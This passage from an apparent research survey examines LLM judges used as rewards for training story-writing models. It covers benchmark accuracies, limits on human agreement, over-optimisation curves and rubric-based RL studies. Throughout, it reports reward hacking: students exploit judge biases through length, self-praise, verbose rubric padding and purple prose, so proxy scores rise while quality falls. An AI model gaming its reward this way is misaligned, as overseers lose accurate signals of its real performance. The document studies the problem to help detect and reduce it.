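|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryReward-Qwen, trained on story preferences | 75.0% | 74.2% | 77.5% | 69.1% | 78.8% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% | 73.3% | 63.4% | 67.6% | 63.7% | 66.0% |
| Grok 3 | 62.4% | 69.8% | 62.6% | 60.3% | 57.5% | 62.8% |
| StoryReward-Llama, trained on story preferences | 61.4% | 53.8% | 64.5% | 67.7% | 60.8% | 62.3% |
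| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.8% | 64.4% | 57.7% | 52.2% | 51.7% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.5% | 60.4% | 55.8% | 48.5% | 53.1% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24.3% | 16.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% | 30.5% | 25.1% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

GPT-4o, Grok, Gemini and Qwen3 all picked the winning story most reliably when its main advantage was fluency. StoryReward-Qwen, which was trained on story preferences, beat GPT-4o by about 15 points on creativity and 14 on coherence, but by less than one point on fluency.

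Language models also helped to label the benchmark. Its premises fall into three groups:

| Premises | How the best story was chosen |
|---|---|
| 394 | Four LLMs largely agreed on a ranking, and annotators checked it |
| 230 | The four LLMs disagreed, so annotators ranked the stories themselves |
| 509 | Annotators confirmed that the one human-written story was the best |

In the first group, the LLMs' ranking was kept whenever an annotator couldn't decide. People ranked the stories without seeing a suggested answer for only about a fifth of the benchmark. A judge that tends to agree with other LLMs' rankings therefore has an advantage on the 394 premises, even where readers would choose differently.

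The 509 premises have the opposite problem. Xia and colleagues assumed that the human-written story was the best of the four and asked annotators only to verify this. They started with 600 premises and dropped 91 on which the annotators were unsure, leaving 509. They therefore recorded no premise on which a machine-written story was clearly better, which is surprising because ordinary readers often like machine-written stories at least as much as human ones.

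These labels affect one of the main findings, that existing reward models favour machine-written stories. These models did much worse when the best story was by a person. Xia and colleagues also tested a prompted judge that used the evaluation method of Chhun and colleagues. It found the best story 94% of the time when machines had written all four and 54% when a person had written the best one. Agreement between LLMs probably raises the first figure, and the assumption that the human story always wins may lower the second. The true gap is therefore probably smaller than 40 points.

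Weighted by the number of premises, these two results average about 76%, slightly above StoryReward-Qwen's score. Prompted judges can therefore score higher on this benchmark than GPT-4o's 66.3%.

Other results also suggest that judges prefer machine-written text. Beluga gave stories by newer models with 7 to 70 billion parameters average ratings between 3.8 and 4.1, but gave HANNA's human stories an average of 3.4. No one collected readers' ratings of those newer stories, so they may deserve the higher ratings. In training, the student writes all the stories, and a judge with this preference would tend to reward the ones that sound most like a large language model.

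StoryReward was trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories. In many pairs, the worse story was a human one that an LLM had rewritten, for example by changing the ending or the tone. Xia and colleagues first tried contrasting human stories directly with machine-written ones, but the resulting model scored below 30% on the benchmark. They suspect that it learned to recognise human writing by superficial signs. The final version may still do this to some extent, since it tends to pick stories with unusually uneven sentence lengths.

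In Xia and colleagues' most relevant test for training, Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and annotators ranked them. StoryReward's pick was worse than another reward model's in fewer than 30% of cases. This is better evidence for using StoryReward as a training reward than the 75.0% figure, because the test used no human-written stories and no labels from LLMs.

### A teacher that scores no better than chance

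Mayer Martins and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as their teacher. It scored 24.3% on StoryRMB, which is no better than guessing, and 58.1% on LitBench, which is only a little better than guessing. These results don't show that the teacher's grades were worthless.

The student's short texts ranged from fragments and nonsense to something close to a story. StoryRMB has almost no differences in basic fluency this large, because even its "fluency" group compares polished stories by large models. A judge that can't tell which of two polished stories is better may still be able to tell a sentence from a random string of words. The experiment gives some evidence that the teacher noticed such large differences, since it gave higher grades to students with more pretraining.

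That evidence is only system-level, however. The teacher also had to compare stories by the same student, and no one has measured how well it did that. The closest available figure gives little reason for confidence. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size, reached a correlation of 0.11 on OpenMEVA's much weaker stories.

The benchmark results matter more as the student improves. Once it writes fluent, coherent stories, the remaining differences between them are the kind that this teacher couldn't recognise in StoryRMB. A student with 7 or 8 billion parameters is near that point when training starts.

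Size alone doesn't explain Llama 3.1 8B's poor result. Qwen3 8B is about as large and got 53.5%, and Llama reached 61.4% after training on story preferences. A small model can therefore be a useful judge, but researchers need to choose it by testing or train it to judge stories.

### How much agreement is possible

A judge can't agree closely with readers who disagree with each other, and HANNA gives a rough idea of the limit this sets. The table shows how reliable the average of the three readers' ratings was, where 1 means that another three readers would produce the same averages. It also shows how consistent Beluga was when it rated the same stories three times.

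| Criterion | Reliability of three readers' average | Beluga's consistency with itself | Highest correlation a perfect judge could expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Coherence | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Empathy | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Surprise | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Engagement | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Complexity | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The last column is the square root of the readers' reliability, a standard statistical limit on how well a judge can correlate with their ratings. Three readers' ratings are noisy, so even a judge whose scores exactly matched what readers think on average would stay below this limit. The average limit is about 0.63, so Beluga's 0.25 on Kendall's scale, or about 0.38 on the ordinary one, is better than it looks. These limits are approximate because the readers' reliability is uncertain. For coherence, the margin of error is almost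 as large as the reliability estimate.

Beluga's repeated judgments agreed with each other far more than different readers' judgments did. This makes Beluga consistent, but not necessarily accurate. Consistent errors are worse than random ones in training because they recur in the same form, so the student can learn from them.

More readers per story would raise the limit, but slowly. HANNA's average reliability is 0.40 with three readers per story, and reaching 0.80 would take about 18. Careless workers may explain part of the disagreement, since OpenMEVA's screened raters agreed with each other much more.

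Some of the disagreement comes from differences in taste, which more ratings from a mixed group would only average over. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) combined five collections totaling 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two stories that reader would rate higher, using 17 measurable features such as sentence length, vocabulary and changes of mood. They grouped the readers by the features that mattered most to them.

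Two profiles emerged. One, consisting mostly of ordinary readers, gave more weight to readability, sentence structure and a rich vocabulary. The other, mostly critics and professional writers, gave more weight to the range of themes, the rhythm of the sentences and shifts in emotion. The groups also differed in how often they preferred machine-written stories:

| Readers | Authors of the human stories | Machine-written story preferred |
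|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Average writers | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | Writing students | 23.0% |
| 6 literary critics | The novelist Patricio Pron | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | Authors published in *The New Yorker* | 2.2% |

The rows with more expert readers also have better human writers and different language models, so the table can't show how much of the difference between rows comes from the readers. The two profiles have the same weakness, since critics and ordinary readers mostly rated different collections.

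In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred human writing to language models' prompted imitations of well-known authors 82.7% of the time, while ordinary readers preferred it 44.0% of the time. Ordinary readers often praised a text for flowing well or being easy to follow, and one complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long".

No single score can satisfy both groups, so anyone who validates a judge has to decide which group's opinion it should match. A judge that correlates highly with one group can correlate poorly with the other. A rubric that emphasises readability and clear structure favours the preferences of ordinary readers, which may be the right choice for simple stories.

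### Judges from 2026

Some recent judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, as Gemini 3 Flash did in *Retell, Reward, Repeat*. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports 89.9% agreement between its judge and people on 100 samples, and 91.6% among the people. These percentages include agreement by chance, which can be high when most stories get the same label.

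*Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026) reports even higher agreement for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.83 on the overall quality of 80 stories. However, this figure measures the reliability of an average over four raters, three of whom were people, so it can be high because the people agreed with each other. It corresponds to an agreement of about 0.55 between two individual raters. People wrote half of the stories and GPT-4.1 wrote the rest, so the raters may have been responding partly to the difference between the two sources.

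In *Spoiler Alert* (2026), a study of tension in machine-written stories, the judge agreed with individual people noticeably less than two people agreed with each other (0.257 versus 0.395, corrected for chance). The judge's figure rose to 0.362 on the cases where both people agreed, which the paper describes as essentially the same as a fourth human rater. But comparing 0.362 with 0.395 is unfair because the cases where people agree are the clearest and therefore the easiest to judge.

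LLM judges agree with readers less often when the texts they compare have no obvious differences. WritingPreferenceBench, a test that covers stories, poems, scripts and other genres, pairs texts that are similar in grammar, factual accuracy and length. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), professional evaluators scored the texts for creativity, style and emotional effect, and a pair counted only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which introduced the test, 14 prompted judges picked the preferred text 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Trained reward models averaged 58.2%. Models that were better at reasoning did not agree with the evaluators more often.

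In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of stories. In each pair, one story came from a model trained to reason at length, such as GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1, and the other from an ordinary model by the same company. Two readers made the same choice only 53.9% of the time.

The readers gave different weights to the five criteria, which included empathy and engagement, but they weren't guessing. Most readers' overall choices closely followed one of the criteria, and for three pairs, all seven readers agreed on at least one judgment. The average of five readers' ratings had a reliability of 0.60 on an earlier set of stories, which included weak ones, and about 0.27 on the new pairs.

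The judge in this study combined several large models, including Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters. Its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with readers' average ratings of the earlier stories. On the new pairs, however, it chose the reasoning model's story 59 times out of 60, while readers gave those stories only 55.2% of their votes. In the DeepSeek pairs, readers slightly preferred the ordinary model's stories, but the judge chose the reasoning model's in 19 of 20.

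Part of the reason may be that the judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. The DeepSeek models' sentences hardly differed in length, so something else must also have influenced the judge, and the test on the earlier stories had not revealed it. A student model trained on this judge's scores would probably write shorter sentences, whether or not readers liked them.

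Reliable human checks can be expensive. With seven readers and 20 pairs per comparison, the same study could reliably detect only a preference of about 63% to 37% or stronger. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) gave up on asking readers to compare their methods directly, because the readers disagreed so much that a reliable answer would have cost too much. They checked a judge against ten readers, then used it to compare the methods.

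The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored how suspenseful or funny a story was at each point, from 0 to 100, and its scores broadly followed the readers' average. But when two of its scores for the same story differed by less than 10 points, it was hard to find a matching difference in the readers' ratings. GRPO has no minimum gap, so it would train on these small differences just as it would on large ones.

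## What training does to the link between score and quality

Researchers usually test a judge before training starts, on stories by models that have never trained on its scores. During training, the story-writing model learns to write more of whatever scored well, which includes both good stories and stories the judge overrated. If the overrated kind becomes more common, the judge agrees with readers less than it did in the test, even though the judge itself hasn't changed.

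### How a rare error becomes a common one

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias, unlike the noise, depends on features of the text that a student can learn to produce, such as its length or a claim that it meets the criteria. Mayer Martins and colleagues deliberately built one such bias into their reward with the length bonus, and the story that contained praise of itself may have benefited from another.

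Take again a judge that overrates stories with a moral, this time with invented figures that show what happens to agreement. The student's stories differ in quality with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and the judge scores them perfectly, except that it gives 2 points too many to any story that closes with a moral. Readers dislike the moral, which costs a story 1 point of quality. A story with a moral therefore scores 1 point more than a comparable story and is 1 point worse. If nothing else about the stories changes, this is what happens as morals become more common:

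| Share of stories with a moral | Change in average quality | Change in average score | Correlation of score and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0.88 |
| 10% | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0.28 |
| 50% | −0.50 | +0.50 | −0.22 |
| 100% | −1.00 | +1.00 | 1.00 |

Researchers who test this judge at the start of training find a correlation of 0.88 between its scores and quality, so they have good reason to trust it. But training makes morals more common, and by the time half the stories have one, the correlation is slightly negative. The last row is the most misleading, because once every story has a moral, the judge makes the same error on all of them and the error no longer affects their order. A new test would then show perfect agreement, even though training on the judge's scores had lowered every story's quality by a point.

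The first flaw to spread during training may not be the one the judge accepts most often. In experiments on mathematics questions, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often the student already produced a flaw by how often the judge accepted it. The product predicted well which flaw would spread first, but the judge's accuracy before training did not help predict this.

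The classic measurements of over-optimisation are in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings were too expensive to collect throughout training, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then trained a student on the smaller models' scores. The large model's scores for the student's output rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Larger reward models and more preference data delayed or softened the decline. A KL penalty didn't improve the quality reached at a given distance from the starting model, and had much the same effect as stopping early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that later work found the same rise and fall in methods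 that train directly on preferences, without a reward model.

### A weak judge and a stand-in for an expert

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, ran a similar experiment on stories, with prompted judges. They trained Qwen3-8B to write stories of about 1,000 words on a suggested topic of one to five words, with 500 prompts for training and 150 for evaluation. Another copy of Qwen3-8B judged the stories and supplied the proxy reward. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model from Anthropic, stood in for a human expert.

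The judge and the expert received the same instructions to write a detailed critique, think about the score and then give a number from 0 to 100. They were told to require logical coherence and sound technique, and to mark down clichés and overwrought writing. The student trained with a version of GRPO, in groups of eight stories and without a KL penalty. Over-optimisation may have started sooner without the penalty, so the timing might not carry over to experiments that use one.

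Ye and Benton first trained the student directly on the expert's scores, which raised its average expert score on the evaluation prompts by 39 points. This took roughly 150,000 graded stories, far more than a human expert could read. They treated that gain as the most that training could achieve and measured the gain from every method that needed fewer expert grades as a share of it.

Training on the weak judge's scores recovered 8% of that gain, or about 3 points. The expert's score rose at first, then fell within a few hundred steps while the judge's score kept rising. Even the 8% is generous, because the researchers had the expert check the student every 50 to 100 steps and kept the last copy from before the decline. Someone without an expert would have seen only the judge's rising score and had no reason to stop.

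### What the expert's critiques were worth

Ye and Benton then used a limited number of expert gradings to improve the weak judge. Their first approach changed only its prompt:

1. The student wrote new stories, and the expert graded some of them.
2. A strong model read ten stories with the judge's and the expert's gradings, and wrote a rubric meant to bring the judge closer to the expert. It did this 20 times.
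3. The researchers measured how well each version agreed with the expert on 800 stories and averaged the scores from the best three.
4. They trained the student 50 steps at a time. After each stretch, the expert graded 100 stories, and a clear fall in its scores sent the researchers back to step 1.

Four rounds recovered up to 35% of the gain, or about 14 points. Nearly all of the improvement came in the first round. After that, the student's stories soon scored close to the maximum under each new rubric, which left the student little to learn from. Creating the rubrics took very few of the roughly 3,000 gradings the expert supplied. Most were used to choose between rubrics and watch for over-optimisation.

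Example gradings in the judge's prompt worked less well. When every topic used the same five examples, some prompts agreed closely with the expert in the initial test, but the student over-optimised against them faster than against rubrics. Separate examples for each topic recovered about 35%. In that run, the expert's score dropped sharply around step 700, when the stories became extremely long and switched between languages.

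The second approach was to fine-tune the judge, which means to continue training its weights, so that it reproduced the expert's critiques and scores. The researchers repeated this at fixed intervals with gradings of the student's latest stories. They also tested critiques without scores and scores without critiques:

| How the judge learned from the expert | Expert gradings | Share of the 39-point gain |
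|---|---|---|
| Same instructions only | Checks only | 8% |
| Rubrics based on critiques | About 3,000 | Up to 35% |
| Example gradings for each topic | About 5,000 | About 35% |
| Fine-tuning on critiques and scores, small | 3,000, then 1,500 per round | About 80% |
| Fine-tuning on critiques and scores, medium | 9,000, then 4,500 per round | About 80% |
| Fine-tuning on critiques and scores, large | 20,000, then 10,000 per round | 100% |
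| Fine-tuning on critiques alone | 3,000, then 1,500 per round | About 80% |
| Fine-tuning on scores alone | 20,000, then 10,000 per round | Over-optimised within 200 steps in every round |

The small version needed up to 20 times fewer gradings than training on the expert directly, and the large version needed about three times fewer. But fine-tuning needs a minimum number of gradings to help. A judge fine-tuned on only a few agreed with the expert less than it had before.

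The last two rows suggest that the critiques matter more than the scores. A critique identifies the faults that lowered a story's score. Without one, the judge has to infer the reason for the score and may learn to rely on a superficial feature. But the judge that learned from scores alone also returned a number straight away, while the others wrote a critique before scoring, which may itself have made them harder to exploit.

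In a smaller test, Ye and Benton took the fine-tuned judges from successive rounds and used each to train a new student from the beginning. On stories similar to the untrained student's, all the judges agreed with the expert about equally well. After several hundred steps, the judges from later rounds agreed with the expert better. Those from the second and third rounds recovered the full gain, but the one from the first round, which had learned only from the untrained student's stories, did not. The later judges had also learned from more gradings overall. Still, testing the judges only on the untrained student's stories would have shown almost no difference between them.

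### When a training step helps

A short calculation shows which kind of agreement matters for a single step. Suppose that the student writes story y for some prompt with probability π(y), and that the expert would give it the score E(y). The average expert score for that prompt is

J = sum of π(y) × E(y)

Training changes the probabilities and leaves each story's expert score alone:

ΔJ = sum of Δπ(y) × E(y)

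Ye and Benton assume that a training step raises or lowers each story's probability in proportion to its advantage A(y), calculated from the weak judge's scores:

Δπ(y) ≈ η × π(y) × A(y)

Here η is a small number that represents the size of the step. Substituting this into the previous line gives

ΔJ ≈ η × average of (expert score × proxy advantage)

Because the advantages average zero, subtracting the expert's mean score from each of the expert's scores doesn't change the result. The result is therefore the covariance between the expert's scores and the proxy advantages, which has the same sign as their correlation. A small training step should improve the stories if that correlation is positive and make them worse if it's negative.

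Take four equally likely stories for one prompt, with two possible sets of expert scores:

| Story | Judge's score | Advantage | Expert's score, case 1 | Expert's score, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1.34 | 60 | 50 |
| B | 7 | 0.45 | 70 | 40 |
| C | 6 | −0.45 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 5 | −1.34 | 40 | 70 |

In case 1, the correlation between the judge and the expert is 0.8, although they disagree about which story is best. In case 2, it is −0.8. With η at 0.1, the step changes the four stories' probabilities from 25% each to about 28.4%, 26.1%, 23.9% and 21.6%. The expert's average score rises from 55 to 55.9 in case 1 and falls to 54.1 in case 2. The judge's average score rises from 6.5 to 6.6 in both, so the two cases can't be told apart from the reward curve.

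With GRPO's advantages, the predicted change is η × correlation × standard deviation of the expert's scores, which in case 1 is 0.1 × 0.8 × 11.2, or about 0.9. The same correlation therefore gives a smaller predicted change when the student's stories are nearly equal in quality. GRPO rescales the spread of the judge's scores, but it can't create differences in quality between the stories.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, reach a similar result for judges that compare two stories at a time. They calculate how much quality improves, on average, when the judge picks one of two stories by the same student:

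gain = average difference in quality × judge's skill above chance

If two stories typically differ by 10 points and the judge picks the better one 60% of the time, the gain is 10 × (0.6 − 0.5), or 1 point. The same accuracy produces a larger gain when the stories differ more. Motwani and colleagues prove that a small training step improves quality in proportion to this gain. Progress stops if the stories become equally good or the judge does no better than chance. Quality falls if the judge starts to pick the worse story more often than the better one. This can happen once training has moved the student towards stories that exploit the judge's errors.

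### Measuring the correlation during training

Ye and Benton correlate the judge's advantages with the expert's separately for each prompt, then average the correlations over prompts. They call this average the advantage correlation. It measures within-model agreement in the form that GRPO needs.

A clear measurement requires about a thousand stories, each graded by the expert. If the expert were a person who spent ten minutes on each story, one measurement would take about 167 hours, and it would apply to the student only at that point in its training.

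Rubrics with a higher advantage correlation at the start of training usually led to better students. The correlation was less reliable for comparing different methods, since some prompts with example gradings had a high correlation and still failed quickly. It tended to fall during training, and fell faster for judges that were easier to over-optimise against.

In the later rounds of the rubric experiment, the correlation was sometimes positive while the expert's scores went down. Ye and Benton estimated the effect of individual steps from the actual changes in the weights, but these estimates were also too optimistic. They almost always predicted progress, even during periods of decline. Around step 560 of one run, the estimate turned negative, but the real drop was much larger.

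The researchers suggest that story quality improves gradually but can collapse suddenly when the text becomes incoherent or far too long. The derivation also assumes that training can change each story's probability independently. In reality, all stories depend on the same weights, so a step that favours slightly longer stories may also make endless ones more likely. The correlation does not reflect this risk if none of the sampled stories is endless.

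### An expert that is also a model

The experiment's main limitation is that no person read the stories. Claude Opus 4.1 is a more capable judge than Qwen3-8B, but its scores are still a proxy for what readers think. When it graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. Human experts would probably differ from one another by more than that, so they might have to grade more stories to improve the judge by the same amount.

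The 39-point gain has the same weakness as Mayer Martins and colleagues' result, because the model that supplied the reward also measured the improvement. Some of the gain may come from features that Claude overrates. One possible sign of trouble is that the student's output lost its variety with further training on the expert's scores. Ye and Benton chose the end point by judging how much variety had been lost. A method that "recovers 100%" has therefore matched the gain that training on Claude's scores had produced by that point, which may be larger or smaller than the improvement readers would notice.

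They also ran each method only once or twice, and runs that differed only in the random seed could over-optimise at different times. That variation is too small to explain the difference between 8% and 80%. The rubrics' advantage over the plain instructions is less certain to hold on other tasks. In a second task, where Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments, the plain instructions recovered 39% of the possible gain and the rubrics about 35%.

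### Stronger judges check rubric training

Other studies from 2026 tracked the same divergence using rubrics with many separate criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter student model to answer medical and science questions. The training judge decided whether each answer met each criterion. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers but had no influence on training.

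Before training, the weaker of two training judges, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. That looks adequate. Mahmoud and colleagues then looked only at new successes, meaning criteria that the judge accepted but had rejected 25 steps earlier. They counted a new success as false if all three panel members rejected it:

| Training judge | False new successes, medical | False new successes, science |
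|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A judge that changes its verdict at random would produce some false successes even without exploitation, but random changes don't explain the rise. By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of the answers newly earning the student credit were wrong in the panel's unanimous view. Students with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on medical questions.

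The stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced the problem but exposed another. When the panel used the rubric to compare medical answers from before and after training, it preferred the trained student's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the untrained student's on 78.4%. The trained student's answers were more complete, but much less concise and somewhat less accurate. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something and only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Even a judge that applies such a rubric correctly will reward an answer for including more and rarely penalise it for the excess.

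In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade Qwen's answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. On medical questions, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in a judge would shift all its scores up or down, but couldn't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise.

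They reduced the damage by leaving out some of the criteria at random at each step, so that a trick that satisfied one criterion was not rewarded every time. With about half of the criteria left out, the average score late in training was 57.4% on science questions, compared with 50.4% for the full rubric, and 30.1% on medical questions, compared with 28.2%. The scores still fell after their peak, but less steeply.

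These studies used factual questions, for which a rubric can list the points an answer should contain. Motwani and colleagues tested rubric training on stories, with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B as the student. GPT-5.2, as an outside judge, compared the student's stories with those of its untrained version. When they used a fixed rubric, the training reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the student's win rate soon levelled off between about 55% and 65%. By this measure, its stories were still better than before training.

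Training students on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence or character development, produced a clearer case of over-optimisation. Performance on that criterion kept improving for 200 steps, but overall quality peaked around step 100 and then declined. A student can therefore get better at what the rubric describes while its stories get worse, much as happened with the medical answers.

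Motwani and colleagues used this result to time their own method, which started with one criterion and added another every 100 steps, up to 13, with half the weight on the newest. A frozen copy of the untrained student compared the eight stories in each group in pairs, and a story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. The win rate against the untrained student reached 73.9% after 1,300 steps, compared with 57.5% for the fixed rubric.

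The researchers credit both the comparisons and the gradual introduction of criteria, but for stories the comparisons seem to matter more. Comparisons using the whole rubric from the start reached a 69.6% win rate. Gradual criteria with ordinary scores reached only 55.7%, slightly less than the fixed rubric. The order of the criteria made no obvious difference, since three random orders did as well as the planned one or better. Adding a KL penalty to the full method, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, lowered the win rate to 50.5% and removed almost the whole gain.

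Two other outside judges preferred the trained student, though by smaller margins. On a different set of writing prompts, it beat its untrained version in 69.3% of comparisons according to GPT-5.2, 65.4% according to DeepSeek V3.2 and 59.2% according to Claude Opus 4.5. But when Claude scored the stories one at a time, it gave the trained student 40.0 out of 100 and the untrained one 40.8.

Motwani and colleagues also had three professional annotators each compare 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written which. The annotators preferred the trained student's story 70.5% of the time, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.55, which is fairly high for fiction. These results are good evidence that a small student can train for more than a thousand steps on a judge no stronger than itself and still write stories that people prefer to its earlier ones. The annotators did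 not read any stories by the student trained on the fixed rubric, so the evidence that the new method prevented over-optimisation comes only from language models.

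## Checking the trained student with other judges and human readers

Evidence that a student's stories improved must come from something other than its teacher's scores. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) gathered more kinds of evidence than most researchers do. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to write stories of several thousand words. LLM judges from three companies then scored its writing, partly on benchmarks with unfamiliar prompts, and two paid annotators read some of it. This student has about seventy times as many parameters as the one Mayer Martins and colleagues trained, so the checks apply to very small models better than the results do.

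### Sixteen criteria and a human story in every group

The training material was 1,388 stories of at most 4,000 words each, taken from 100 published anthologies. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote a prompt to fit each story and also served as the teacher. It scored the student's stories on six positive criteria, which could add up to 100 points in total, and ten negative ones, which could subtract up to 151. The positive criteria include plot, characters, voice and vivid scenes. The negative ones include contradictions, stock phrases, over-explained themes and wooden dialogue. The teacher could also add or subtract up to 8 points for merits or faults that the rubric doesn't list, so a story could score anything from −159 to 108. It had to justify its score on each of the sixteen criteria and quote the story for each fault.

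The student trained with GRPO and wrote five stories per prompt. The sixth member of each group was the human story from the anthology, which the teacher scored in the same way. Rajendhran and colleagues added it because a student's own stories tend to earn similar scores as training goes on, leaving little to learn from. The mean and standard deviation came from the student's five stories alone:

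advantage of the human story = weight × (its reward − student's mean) / student's standard deviation

The weight rose from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. Suppose the student's stories receive rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the human story receives 0.6. The student's best story has an advantage of 1.58 and the human story has one of 1.90, so in this group training pushes the student most strongly towards the human story, which gives it an example to copy.

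The whole run took 48 hours on four graphics processors and cost just under $500, including about $60 for the teacher.

### Short stories and purple prose

Two failures shaped the reward. The first was that short stories got inflated scores. Most of the penalties are for faults in particular sentences, and a text with fewer sentences gives the teacher fewer faults to find. A strong penalty for missing the requested length often made training unstable, so the researchers combined a milder one with a factor that shrinks a short story's reward:

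reward = (gate × rubric score / 108 − penalties) × length factor

length factor = the larger of 0.15 and √(words written / words requested)

The penalties cover repetition, empty output and stories far from the requested length. The gate falls to 0 for badly malformed texts, so they get no quality reward.

If a prompt asks for 2,000 words, a full-length story with a rubric score of 54 and no repetition earns 54 / 108, or 0.50. A 1,000-word story with the same score and no repetition has a length penalty of 0.32 and a length factor of 0.71, so it earns (0.50 − 0.32) × 0.71, or about 0.13. The factor works less well for bad stories, because if the part in brackets is negative, a smaller factor brings the reward closer to zero. This favours the shorter of two bad stories that are otherwise equal.

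The second failure was that students trained towards the positive criteria wrote ornate, metaphor-laden prose, perhaps because the rubric gave up to 35 points for a distinctive voice and vivid scenes. Rajendhran and colleagues added a tenth negative criterion, worth up to 20 points, for forced metaphors, too many comparisons and sentences that sound literary but mean nothing. One of the rubric's examples is "his thoughts moved like the silence of forgotten umbrellas".

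The student still wrote purple prose and forced metaphors after training with the new penalty. On a separate rubric where 20 is the worst score, its score for purple prose fell from 15.5 to 14.5 during training, and its score for forced poetry or metaphor fell from 17.4 to 16.3. Stories by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, scored 6.8 and 8.4. The researchers suspect that the habit comes from the original model and is harder to train away than faults such as generic language. They did not train a comparable student without the penalty, so the penalty's effect is unknown.

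### Scores from other judges

The main held-out judge was GPT-5.4, which was not used in training. It applied the training rubric to stories written for 180 new prompts, which asked for between 1,000 and 12,000 words. The student's average score rose from 18.5 before training to 52.1 after. Human stories from the anthologies averaged 68.7.

The other benchmarks changed more than the judge. EQ-Bench Longform is a different rubric for the same 180 prompts. EQ-Bench Creative, WritingBench and LongBench-Write have their own prompts and criteria, and the last two include texts that aren't stories. The larger model in the last column, Qwen3.5-27B, had no story training from the researchers:

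| Test | Judge | Before training | After training | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training rubric | GPT-5.4 | 18.5 | 52.1 | 42.8 |
| EQ-Bench Longform | GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 59.8 | 57.5 |
| EQ-Bench Creative | GPT-5.4 | 59.2 | 70.3 | 68.9 |
| WritingBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| LongBench-Write | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.1 | 81.2 | 77.8 |

The student improved on every test, so it had learned more than how to please one judge using one rubric. However, its 33.6-point gain on the training rubric varied widely with story length. The gain was about 22 points for stories of up to 4,000 words, the lengths used in training, and about 56 points for stories of 8,000 to 12,000 words, where the untrained model averaged only −11.8. Much of the overall gain therefore comes from the student no longer doing so badly on long stories. That is a real improvement, but it is weak evidence that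 the student got better at writing 80-word stories.

Most of the improvement came from the teacher's scores rather than the human examples. A student trained without human stories in its groups reached 49.7 on the training rubric, 2.4 points less than the student trained with them. The difference was larger at 8,000 to 12,000 words, where the student trained without human stories scored 37.7 and the other scored 44.1. Rajendhran and colleagues trained each student once, so they can't say how much of these differences is due to chance. A third student, which only imitated the human stories, scored −60.6 and wrote more than twice the requested length on average.

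That failed student's score revealed a fault in one of the benchmarks. The published EQ-Bench Longform formula gave the student 41.9, well above the untrained model's 32.2. The formula counts forced metaphors five times as heavily as most other criteria, and broken, repetitive text contains almost none. The researchers therefore weighted all twelve criteria equally, which lowered the failed student's score to 26.0, below the untrained model's. Their main student improved under both formulas.

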